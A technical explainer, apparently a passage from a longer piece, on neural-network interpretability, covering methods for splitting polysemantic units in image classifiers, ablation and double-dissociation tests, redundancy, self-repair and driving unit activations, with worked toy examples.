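$$\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x \in X_t}\left[\frac{A_c(x)}{\sum_i A_i(x)} > \tau\right] > p$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of the class, and the square bracket is 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With their settings, $\tau = 0.03$ and $p = 0.75$, a unit must supply more than 3% of the total attribution on more than three quarters of the images. The layer has 2,048 units, so the average share is about 0.05%, and the 3% cut-off is about 60 times the average.

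A unit that is relevant to two classes is only a candidate, because it may detect something they share, as a fur detector would for two breeds of dog. To find out, Hesse and colleagues go back one layer. For each unit $i$ in the preceding layer, they compute how much it contributes to the candidate's activation and average this over the class's training images. The list of these averages is the class's average relevance vector. They then compare the vectors $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$ of the two classes by their cosine similarity:

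$$\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{r}') = \frac{\sum_i r_i r'_i}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}'\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if both classes excite the unit through the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no inputs in common. The unit counts as polysemantic for that pair if the cosine is below 0.5.

The toy units P and Q fall at the two extremes. With the inputs in the order hole, roof, mouthpiece, P has the vector (2, 0, 0) for both classes, so its cosine is 1. Q has (0, 2, 0) for birdhouses and (0, 0, 2) for ocarinas, so its cosine is 0. A unit with a weight of 1 from each detector has (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so its cosine is 0.5. On both classes, half of that unit's activation comes from the shared feature.

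The paper's main example is unit 1660, which is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its cosine is 0.47, so it only just qualifies as polysemantic. The two classes clearly don't excite it through entirely separate inputs, as they would for Q. But we can't conclude that nearly half of the unit's activation has a shared source, because with hundreds of inputs the same cosine can arise in many ways.

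Hesse and colleagues picked all three thresholds by hand. The supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* supports the choice of 0.5 with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning. For every pair of classes that depend on the same unit, the researchers plotted the cosine against how close the two class names are in WordNet. Almost all the pairs with a cosine below 0.5 had names far apart in the hierarchy.

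This makes it unlikely that many of the low-cosine units are just dog detectors. But it doesn't address the objection that classes with unrelated names, such as "birdhouse" and "ocarina", may share a visual feature. Only the low cosine can provide evidence against that. Pairs with distant names and a *high* cosine would also be interesting, because one would expect to find units like P among them.

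### Splitting unit 1660

Hesse and colleagues next sort the unit's inputs into cauliflower, clock and shared groups. An input goes into the cauliflower group if its average relevance for cauliflowers, multiplied by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, still exceeds its average relevance for clocks. The clock group uses the same rule with the classes swapped, and the remaining inputs count as shared. Hesse and colleagues set $\rho$ automatically to the value that makes the resulting channels respond most selectively to the two classes' training images.

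They then replace the unit with three channels, each a copy of the original with some of its inputs cut:

- The clock channel keeps the clock inputs and the shared inputs.
- The cauliflower channel keeps the cauliflower inputs and the shared inputs.
- The residual channel keeps only the shared inputs.

Adding the clock and cauliflower channels would count the shared inputs twice, so the network subtracts the residual channel once:

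$$u = u_{clock} + u_{cauliflower} - u_{residual}$$

Suppose the clock inputs contribute 3.0 on one picture, the cauliflower inputs 0.2 and the shared inputs 0.5, so the original unit has an activation of 3.7. The three channels then have activations of 3.5, 0.7 and 0.5, and 3.5 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 3.7. Later layers still receive 3.7, so the split doesn't change any of the network's predictions.

On validation images of digital clocks, the clock channel closely tracked unit 1660, while the cauliflower channel barely responded. On images of cauliflowers, the roles were reversed. Optimised images partly support this separation. The image for the original unit mixes cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks, while the images for the two new channels are purer, although the clock channel's image still contains traces of cauliflower. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these traces may come from inputs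 the two channels still share.

The same procedure, applied to every unit in the layer with a cosine below 0.5, gave these average activations as a percentage of the original unit's:

| Images | Channel for the first class | Channel for the second class | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | about 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | about 0% |

The averages leave out pictures on which the original unit supplied less than 3% of the attribution, since dividing by a tiny activation would give a meaningless result. The averages should also satisfy the equation above, but 114 − 9 is 105 and 125 − 21 is 104. The paper doesn't explain this small discrepancy.

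The sorting rule can produce figures above 100% and below zero because some inputs have negative weights and so inhibit the unit. An inhibitor that is active mainly on clock pictures has a more negative relevance for clocks than for cauliflowers, so the rule puts it in the cauliflower group. Suppose that on a clock picture the clock inputs add 11 and such an inhibitor subtracts 1, for a total of 10. The clock channel is then at 11, or 110% of the original, and the cauliflower channel is at −1, or −10%.

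These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the shared-feature objection. If both classes excited the unit through the same inputs, as with P, cutting the inputs that drive it on one class would have silenced it on the other too. For unit 1660, the results also give some evidence on the use claim, because the relevance criterion requires the unit to supply more than 3% of the attribution for both classes. But the paper never removes a replacement channel to see which class is affected, and it reports no accuracy for either class.

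### When separate inputs don't mean separate features

A single feature can reach a unit by two routes. InceptionV1's dog-head unit, described in the first section, combines separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. If photographers happened to take one breed mostly from the left and another mostly from the right, the unit's average relevance vectors for the two breeds would have little in common. The procedure would then split the unit in two, although it detects only dog heads. The WordNet check would catch this case because both classes are dogs. It would miss a feature that reaches the unit by two routes in classes with unrelated names, such as a bumpy white texture that arrives through one set of inputs in close-ups and another set at a distance.

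The opposite error is to mistake a polysemantic unit for one that detects a shared feature. This can happen if superposition has already mixed clocks and cauliflowers in the preceding layer. The same input units will then respond to both, so the cosine will be high. Tracing the inputs back through several layers might reveal the earlier mixing.

Cutting inputs also doesn't show which part of the picture excites the unit. The cauliflower inputs may respond to leaves or plates, so the image edits described earlier are still needed to show that florets excite unit 1660.

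### Clustering a unit's inputs without class labels

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use similar attributions but don't need to know the classes. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly and compute how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed to the activation for each image. They then use k-means to sort these 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit. They don't change the network, and they assign a new image to the virtual unit with the most similar contributions.

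In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, this method separated images of lipstick from images of boars in one unit, and printed letters from orcas in another. A few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units look clearly polysemantic by the researchers' measure of how far apart a unit's images are. The researchers also show five units picked at random, and consider three of them polysemantic and two not.

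Dreyer and colleagues tested the clusters by cropping each image to the part that mattered to the unit and using CLIP to compare the crops. Crops from the same cluster were more alike, and crops from different clusters less alike, than when the researchers clustered images by the whole layer's activations. One reason is that a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. Two pictures may produce very different layer activations because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat, even though a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon responds to the same thing in both.

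The appendix includes what may be a real counterpart of unit P. Unit 271 fires for toy windmills and for dogs, and CLIP sorts the unit's images into those two groups. But the contributions from the preceding layer are similar for both, and Dreyer and colleagues think the unit detects triangular shapes, which appear in the windmill blades and the dogs' ears. Someone who saw only the top images would probably call this unit polysemantic, and an ablation that harmed both a windmill class and a dog breed would seem to confirm it. Nobody has yet edited the images to check whether triangles alone activate the unit.

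Unit 271 is also a reason to doubt CLIP as a measure of how well the method works. If two groups of images excite a unit through the same inputs, the method is right to keep them together, but its score drops when CLIP separates them. Dreyer and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different or what the network processes differently.

Another difficulty is that k-means returns a preset number of clusters, so a unit that detects only dog heads still yields two virtual units if the user requests two. The experiments also measure only the unit's response, not any logit or the accuracy on any class.

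### Splitting units with DUNE

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, combine the two approaches. Like PURE, their method works without class labels, and like the earlier split of unit 1660 it produces real channels that add up exactly to the original. It has four steps:

1. Collect the positions, across a large set of images, where the unit activates most strongly.
2. At each position, multiply every input's activation by its weight to get its contribution to the unit. Scale each list of contributions to the same length, so that only the proportions matter, and cluster the lists.
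3. Create one subunit per cluster and divide the unit's weights among them. If an input contributes much more to one group of subunits than to the others, that group gets its whole weight. If no group clearly dominates, all the subunits get equal shares.
4. Add the subunits together to recover the original activation.

Suppose a unit has three subunits and an input with a weight of 0.6. If the input clearly belongs to the first subunit, that subunit gets the full 0.6 and the others get nothing. If the input belongs to no subunit in particular, each gets 0.2. The weights add up to 0.6 in both cases, so this method needs no residual channel.

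The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of points and determines the number of clusters itself. It can find just one, in which case the unit is not split. Bağcı and colleagues show one such unit and others that split into as many as eight clusters.

Their main experiment used the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, and compared the subunits with the original units:

| Measure | Original units | DUNE subunits | Best other method |
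|---|---|---|---|
| C-Score: similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most | 36.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| SIM@1: how well a single concept predicts activation on new images | 10.5 | 34.1 | 33.0 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Most of the other methods were sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent each of a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. They usually lose some information, and accuracy with them fell as low as 77.6%. The best figures in the last column come from different methods. The one that matched DUNE's accuracy did much worse than DUNE on the other two measures.

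The results for a convolutional network are weaker. In ConvNeXtV2, splitting the units raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7 but SIM@1 only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the best autoencoder reached 33.0. When three vision-language models compared pairs of top-image sets for coherence, the subunits ranked fourth of six and the original units last. So the images that most strongly activate a subunit are more alike than those for an original unit, but a single concept predicts a subunit's activation over all images only slightly better.

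In one DINOv2 run, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units. Perhaps nearly all of them are polysemantic, but the clustering may also separate variants of a single feature, like the left-facing and right-facing dogs. A random division of the weights did substantially worse on the measures of coherence, so the clusters reflect real structure in the inputs. But this comparison doesn't show whether the clusters are unrelated features or variants of one feature.

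Unlike the other two papers, *DUNE* includes a test of what the separated parts do to a model's output, although the output is a caption and not a class. The model was LLaVA-OneVision, which describes pictures in words. Bağcı and colleagues tried to make it leave one object out of its description and keep the others. For a picture with a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake, ranked the subunits by how much each one favoured "Yes" over "No", and suppressed those at the top. They did the same with whole units and repeated the test on 2,955 combinations of a picture and an object:

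| What they suppressed | Captions that no longer mention the object | Other objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 97% |
| Whole units, set to zero | 19% | 78% |
| Whole units, pushed to minus half their maximum | 55% | 41% |
| Subunits with 80% of the evidence for "Yes", set to zero | 54% | 67% |
| All subunits that favoured "Yes", set to zero | 69% | 56% |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because the target object disappeared about equally often in both. Suppressing subunits preserved 67% of the other objects, while suppressing whole units preserved only 41%. This is evidence that parts of units can affect the output more specifically than whole units do.

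The test doesn't show that any one unit carries two features that the model uses separately. The suppressed subunits came from many units, and the test kept only those that supported the target object. Showing this would require another experiment that suppresses the cake subunit of one unit, then the other subunits of the same unit, and compares what disappears from the caption.

### A double dissociation within one unit

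One could test both claims by cutting unit 1660's clock inputs and measuring how well the classifier recognizes clocks and cauliflowers, then restoring those inputs, cutting the cauliflower inputs and measuring again. If the unit carries two features and the classifier uses both, the first cut should make the classifier worse at recognizing clocks but not cauliflowers, and the second should do the reverse.

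This pattern is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage. Both results are needed. If cutting the clock inputs harmed only clocks, clocks might just be more sensitive to any disturbance. That wouldn't explain why the other cut harms only cauliflowers. Meyes and colleagues found class-specific damage by removing different units, but here both effects have to come from inside one unit.

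The possible results would mean different things:

| What the unit carries | Cut the clock inputs | Cut the cauliflower inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, both used | Only clocks suffer | Only cauliflowers suffer |
| Two features, only the clock feature used | Only clocks suffer | Neither suffers |
| One feature, through shared inputs | Both suffer | Both suffer |

In the last row, the unit has few inputs that clearly belong to one class, so the cuts would have to include inputs that serve both classes.

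For a unit in the last layer, published figures suggest how the logits would change. Cutting the clock inputs leaves exactly the cauliflower channel. Hesse and colleagues report that, on average, the channel for one class has −9% or −21% of the original activation on images of the other class, and 114% or 125% on images of its own. Once negative values become zero, each cut should remove the unit's whole contribution to one class's logit and slightly increase its contribution to the other's. If unit 1660 is typical, that is a double dissociation in the logits. It might be less clean in practice because cutting the convolution's inputs leaves the skip connection in place.

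Removing a unit might hardly change accuracy. If the unit supplies 3% of a logit of 15, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.45, and at least seven of a class's 50 validation images would have to go from right to wrong for the drop in accuracy to be significant by McNemar's test. The experiment should therefore also report changes in the logits, and check that the spared class changes less than the harmed one, because a small test set could miss damage to the spared class.

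We would learn more from ablation results in an earlier layer, such as the one containing the cat-and-car unit 4e:55, because there we can't work out a unit's effect on the logits from its response.

Two precautions would prevent a misleading result:

- **Apply the same cut to every picture.** PURE assigns each picture to one virtual unit, so it would be easy to "remove the clock unit" by zeroing the original unit on pictures assigned to clocks. Cauliflowers would escape harm only because nobody had intervened on their pictures. P would pass this test as easily as Q.
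- **Compare with other cuts of the same size.** Removing a random set of inputs that contributes equally to the unit's activation should harm both classes if the damage depends only on how much signal is lost.

None of the three papers on splitting units reports this experiment:

| Work | Did it test the unit's response? | Did it test the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | Yes, on images of both classes | No; attribution only |
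| Dreyer and colleagues | Yes, by clustering the strongest images | No |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Yes, on strongest images and new ones | Captions, with subunits pooled from many units |

No double dissociation within a single convolutional unit has turned up elsewhere either, though one may exist. The closest result comes from language models. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of single neurons in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 into directions that each correspond to a small set of related words. Removing one direction from a neuron's input weights lowered the neuron's activation on texts that matched that direction and left it about the same on others.

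That result shows a dissociation in one neuron's activation, not in the model's answers. Avrahamy and colleagues also removed directions from the output weights and found that the neuron stopped promoting particular concepts. But they derived the input and output directions separately, so the results don't show that a given input feature causes a given effect on the output. For unit 1660, cutting the clock inputs and measuring both logits would test that connection directly.

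## If removing a unit leaves a class unharmed, does that class not use it?

Not necessarily. Suppose a unit fires for cats and cars, but ablating it lowers accuracy only on cat classes. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier ignores the unit's response to cars. At least four other explanations fit the same result, and accuracy alone can't separate them:

| Why the car classes escaped harm | Car logit after removing this unit alone | Test that identifies the explanation |
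|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't use the car response | No change | Remove other car-responsive units first; removing this one as well still changes nothing |
| Other units carry the same feature | Little or no change | Remove those units first; removing this one now lowers the logit a lot |
| The logit fell, but no prediction changed | Clear fall | Compare logits instead of accuracy |
| Later layers compensate | Little or no change | Remove the unit while holding the compensating units at their original values; the logit now falls a lot |
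| Many units each carry a little of the feature | Small fall | Remove larger and larger groups of those units; the falls add up |

All these tests require images that activate the unit. Unit 4e:55 responds to the fronts of cars. If only 10 of a class's 50 validation images show a front and the unit doesn't activate on the other 40, zeroing it can't affect those 40, so the average effect across the class will be a fifth of the average effect on the 10 images that show a front.

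A fall in the logit that changes no prediction is easy to detect, as in the example of the invented clock-and-cauliflower unit, but the other explanations are harder to check.

### Firing without effect

Units often fire without contributing much to the output. Melander and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to estimate how much each channel in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's highest logit. In every layer they examined, contribution was concentrated in fewer channels than activation was. Some channels fired strongly but lowered the logit.

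Removing a unit may leave a class unharmed because the unit's outgoing weights are close to zero. The unit's effects may also cancel, because a unit in the middle of a network has many routes to a logit, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found an example in a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer fired on pictures of 3s but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". It had 16,384 routes to that logit. In total, the routes that raised the logit and the routes that lowered it were each about as strong as they were for digits whose logits the unit did affect, but for "3" they nearly cancelled.

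The researchers chose this unit because its contribution tracked its activation poorly, so the example doesn't show how common cancellation is. They also found partial cancellation in a small convolutional network, but that network predicts the activity of mouse retinal cells rather than classifying images.

### Units that back each other up

*Missed causes* are a familiar problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If we take away just one rock, the bottle still breaks, so neither seems to matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, so researchers may have to search over sets of components.

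However, two units that detect cars don't automatically compensate for each other's removal. In the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, each logit is a weighted sum, so if two identical units each add 1.0 to the car logit, removing one lowers the logit by 1.0 even though the other remains. Removing a redundant unit can leave accuracy unchanged, but it leaves the logit unchanged only if some later step responds the same way to one copy as to two.

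A small network shows how this can happen. Units A and B both output 1 on car pictures and 0 on others. Two later units, E and I, read both of them. E raises the car logit and I lowers it:

$$E = \max(0,\ A + B), \qquad I = \max(0,\ A + B - 1), \qquad z_{car} = E - I$$

| Intervention on a car picture | E | I | Car logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
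| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold I at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either car unit alone has no effect on the car logit, but removing both eliminates it. As the last row shows, unit I inhibits the car logit in the intact network and becomes inactive when we remove A, which makes up for the loss in E. Redundancy in one layer can therefore look like compensation in the next.

A unit with similar activations won't necessarily make up for the one removed. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish "prunable" units, whose removal barely changes the output, from "redundant" units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations. They prove that a network can have either kind without the other. For example, two identical units with weights of 10 and −9 to the car logit act like one unit with a weight of 1. Each is redundant, but removing either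 one greatly changes the logit.

Casper and colleagues also trained several kinds of network at different widths. In nearly all of them, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Null results from single-unit ablations are therefore probably more common in wide networks.

Removing units in many combinations can give credit to units that back each other up. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does this with Shapley values, a game-theory measure that averages a unit's effect over every possible order of adding the units. In the toy network, A and B each add 1 to the logit if added before the other and 0 if added after, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

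This score can't distinguish two units that back each other up from two that contribute equally. Two units that each add ½ to the logit would get the same scores as a backup pair, although removing one of them would halve the logit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar objection about groups of whole models, using an example in which two copies each get positive credit even though either one is dispensable. For a pair of units, it is more informative to report the logit with both, with each alone and with neither.

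### A car feature spread over dog detectors

InceptionV1 seems to contain a real case in which many units share a feature. Olah and colleagues describe unit 447 in mixed4c as a pure car unit that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. Liu and colleagues note that the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it.

In the next module, mixed4d, the outgoing weights of 4c:447 spread the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another pure car unit. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a pure car signal before mixing it with dogs.

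These weights imply a prediction about ablation. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so any signal from 4c:447 must pass through mixed4d to reach later modules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten dog units in mixed4d carry equal shares of the signal, and that removing 4c:447 reduces a car class's lead over its nearest rival by 1.5. For a picture on which the lead is 1.0, we would expect:

| Units removed | Fall in the car's lead | Prediction |
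|---|---|---|
| 4c:447 | 1.50 | Wrong |
| One of the ten in mixed4d | 0.15 | Correct |
| Six of the ten | 0.90 | Correct |
| Seven of the ten | 1.05 | Wrong |
| All ten | 1.50 | Wrong |

Removing any one of the ten units leaves the car prediction unchanged, although together they carry the whole signal. The same unit may matter much more for dog pictures, so ablating it could lower accuracy on a dog breed without harming any car class, just as removing the cat-and-car unit lowered accuracy only on cats.

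The calculation assumes that the effects add up, but real drops would do so only roughly because later layers contain thresholds. Even so, this pattern differs from the one for A and B, where each removal has no effect alone but the two together remove everything.

Removing ten dog units would also damage dog recognition, and such a large disturbance might harm car recognition for unrelated reasons. A more precise test would cut only the weights from 4c:447 to those ten units. The units would keep their other inputs, so car recognition should get worse without affecting dog recognition. If the ten units carry the whole signal, cutting these weights should harm car recognition as much as removing 4c:447 does. If the harm is smaller, some of the signal travels through other units.

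No one appears to have published either the group ablation or the weight cut. Olah and colleagues inferred the circuit from its weights and report no ablation of it, though they say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The earlier experiments that removed sets of units from AlexNet and VGG-16 show that a class can depend much more on a group of units than on any one of them. But the researchers chose those units for the damage their removal caused, so the experiments don't test whether the units share one feature.

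### Selectivity, activity and group ablation

A layer has far too many possible groups of units to test them all. Selectivity for a class is an unreliable guide to which units to remove, because earlier studies found only an inconsistent relationship between selectivity and damage. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that the units' activity also matters. They tested AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

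For each class and layer, they computed every unit's average activation on the class and on a random selection of other classes. A unit's selectivity was the difference between the two averages, and its magnitude was its overall activity. They sorted the units into four strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four by magnitude, producing 16 groups of equal size.

They then zeroed one group at a time and measured the "rank deficit", the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking, so a fall from first to fourth is a deficit of three. The AlexNet experiment used 2,500 images from 50 classes, and the others used eight classes.

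In all four networks, the group of units that was both most selective and most active caused the largest average deficit. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The largest deficit for "junco", a bird, was less than 60 places and came from removing units in the penultimate layer. Few other groups had much effect in AlexNet and VGG16, but some did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

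Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise a class from the activations of one group of units. The probes did well with highly selective units, including units that responded *less* to the target class than to others, but removing those units didn't affect the network's ability to identify the class. So a group can contain enough information to recognise cars even if the network doesn't depend on it to do so.

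The formula for the last layer helps explain why selectivity is an unreliable guide. How far a logit falls when a unit is removed depends on the unit's weight and average activation, but the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues does not include the weight or the overall level of activity. A unit that averages 0.02 on cars and zero elsewhere has the maximum index of 1, but with a weight of 0.5, it adds only 0.01 to the car logit. A unit with the same weight that averages 2.0 on cars and 1.5 elsewhere has an index of 0.14 and adds 1.0.

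This could also explain the null result for cars. If the cat-and-car unit fires strongly for cats and weakly for cars, removing it lowers the car logit much less than the cat logit.

The experiment has three weaknesses. Zeroing very active units causes a larger disturbance than zeroing less active ones, and Hayne and colleagues didn't compare it with other disturbances of the same size. The rank deficit measures only the target class, so it doesn't show whether the ablation harmed other classes as much. Like accuracy, it also doesn't change when the correct class's logit falls but remains the highest.

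### Apparent self-repair

Later layers sometimes seem to compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one layer of a language model changed later layers' effects on the output in ways that partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of this compensation to a small share of neurons, but concluded that other mechanisms were probably involved.

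This happens in a single run with the weights unchanged, unlike the recovery through retraining described earlier. Meyes and colleagues also saw recovery through retraining after they removed 25% of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19. One more pass through the training data brought top-5 accuracy back to within a percentage point of its original level.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage. They tested four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

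The researchers varied the core neurons' activations by degrees. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's activation minus the statement's. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2, which pushes the activation well below its value for the false statement rather than just removing the neuron's signal.

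For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the correct verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contributions approximately followed straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and $\gamma_r$ is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a "counterweight", which supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

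Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation lifts opposition that was already present. Unit I in the toy network provides this kind of opposition, inhibiting the car logit while A is present and stopping when A is removed. On this account, a unit can give a null result without having a large net effect, because it pushes the output one way directly and the other way through its counterweights. The routes in the digit network cancelled in much the same way.

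Even for language models, the evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers selected components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also tested GPT-2 Small on another task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. They didn't study convolutional networks.

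Part of the argument still applies to convolutional classifiers. An ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so each later unit still computes the same function of its inputs. Any apparent repair is that function's response to a changed input. The idea of a dose also applies. If a unit's activation is 3 on a picture of a car and zero on the same picture without the car, zeroing the unit is a dose of exactly −1, so zeroing doesn't overshoot as it does in the language-model example.

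The straight-line rule may not apply to convolutional units, because they usually output zero when their total is negative. Suppose a backup unit computes $\max(0,\ B - A)$. When A and B are both 1, it outputs 0, but if we remove A, it outputs 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls this preemption, where an active cause prevents another from having an effect. Such a unit would be a true backup, because removing A turns it on rather than releasing an opposing effect that was already present.

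InceptionV1's dog-head circuit would be a good place to look for counterweights, because its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other. Removing a left-facing detector might reduce the inhibition on the right-facing pathway, so that the unit both pathways excite loses less activation than expected. This doesn't appear to have been tested either.

### How much can a null result rule out?

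A null result puts an upper limit on the unit's own contribution when all the other units are intact. Testing more pictures lowers that limit. If none of 50 independent car predictions changes, the true rate of change could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. With 200 pictures, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

Logits give a more sensitive limit on the unit's effect. Suppose ablation lowers the car logit by an average of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. The unit then probably adds no more than 0.05 on average to the car logit for pictures like these. If cars typically lead their nearest rival by 3.0, this unit alone matters little. But 60 units that each add 0.05 to the car logit, and nothing to the rival's, could together supply the whole lead.

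To argue that the classifier doesn't use the unit's response to cars, we would need to show that removing the unit still has no effect after we remove various combinations of other car-responsive units. With 19 others, there are over 500,000 combinations, so we would test a sample. Consistently null results would make a backup role unlikely, but they wouldn't rule out a contribution too small for the test to detect.

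## What does driving a unit do to the classifier's output?

Driving a unit means setting its activation higher than the image would make it and measuring how the class logits change. Driving works on any image, such as a photo of a blank wall, whereas ablation has no effect where the unit is already at zero. If driving 4e:55 on a blank wall raised the logits of both cats and cars, that would show that the unit can influence both groups of classes, whatever normally makes it fire.

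### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on an image and record every logit.
2. Run it again, either adding a fixed amount to the unit's activation or replacing the activation with a fixed value.
3. Repeat this at several strengths, from zero up to the highest activation the unit reaches on real images.
4. Plot each class's logit against the strength, then do the same for other images.

Adding a value to a unit's activation isn't equivalent to replacing the activation with that value. Adding 2 raises the activation by 2 on every image. Fixing it at 2 raises it by 2 on images where it was 0, but lowers it by 3 where it was 5.

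We can also drive the unit at one position or across its whole map. If the network averages a 7-by-7 map, adding 7 at one position raises the average by 0.14, while adding 7 everywhere raises it by 7. Unit 4e:55 is in an earlier layer, and driving it everywhere would imitate a picture tiled with car fronts, so driving it at a single position or in a small patch is more realistic.

A sensible ceiling for the unit's activation is the level it exceeds at only 1% of positions across many images, which Bau and colleagues used when they forced units on in an image generator. Another option is to copy the unit's activation map from a photograph of a car into a different picture. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) did something similar in convolutional classifiers, replacing the maps of chosen channels with their maps from an adversarially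 altered copy of the image. It then measured whether the prediction changed and the overall size of the change in the logits, which doesn't show which classes rose.

### The last layer

In the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50, the weighted sum tells us the result in advance. Raising unit $k$'s average activation by $\delta$ changes the logit of class $c$ by

$$\Delta z_c = W_{ck}\,\delta$$

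The image doesn't appear in this formula, so every image gets the same push. Take the invented clock-and-cauliflower unit, with weights of 0.8 for "wall clock" and 0.6 for "cauliflower", and drive it on a picture of a dog. Suppose its weight for the dog's class is zero:

| Added to the unit's average | Dog | Wall clock | Cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
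| 5 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 10.2 |

The prediction changes from "dog" to "wall clock" and never becomes "cauliflower", although the logits for "wall clock" and "cauliflower" both rise steadily. Someone who recorded only the prediction would call this a clock unit. The prediction also changes only at a strength far above 2.0, the unit's average activation on clock pictures in the earlier example.

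Probabilities can also mislead, by making a unit's effect seem to depend on the image when the change to the logit is the same. With two classes, adding 1.2 to one logit raises that class's probability from 50% to 77% if the logits were equal, but only from 0.09% to 0.30% if it was 7 below the other.

The slopes of the logit curves are the unit's outgoing weights, which we could have read from the network, so we can't learn from them which feature makes the unit fire. Units P and Q from the birdhouse example have the same outgoing weights, so driving them gives identical curves, even though P detects one feature and Q detects two. For the same reason, driving unit 1660 would show its weights for clocks and cauliflowers but not whether the two classes excite it through different inputs.

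### Earlier layers

In an earlier layer, the effect of driving a unit can depend on what else is active. Suppose a cat-and-car unit $U$ feeds two units in the next layer. One also takes input from a fur detector $F$ and raises the cat logit, while the other takes input from a metal detector $M$ and raises the car logit:

$$C = \max(0,\ U + F - 1.5), \qquad K = \max(0,\ U + M - 1.5)$$

Each detector outputs 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Driving $U$ gives these values:

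| Picture | $U = 0$ | $U = 1$ | $U = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, no metal | C = 0, K = 0 | C = 0.5, K = 0 | C = 2.5, K = 1.5 |
| Metal, no fur | C = 0, K = 0 | C = 0, K = 0.5 | C = 1.5, K = 2.5 |
| Neither | C = 0, K = 0 | C = 0, K = 0 | C = 1.5, K = 1.5 |

Driving $U$ at a strength of 1 raises the cat logit on pictures with fur and the car logit on pictures with metal. At a strength of 3, $U$ exceeds both thresholds on its own, so both logits rise on every picture. An experiment that used only the higher strength would miss most of the effect of context.

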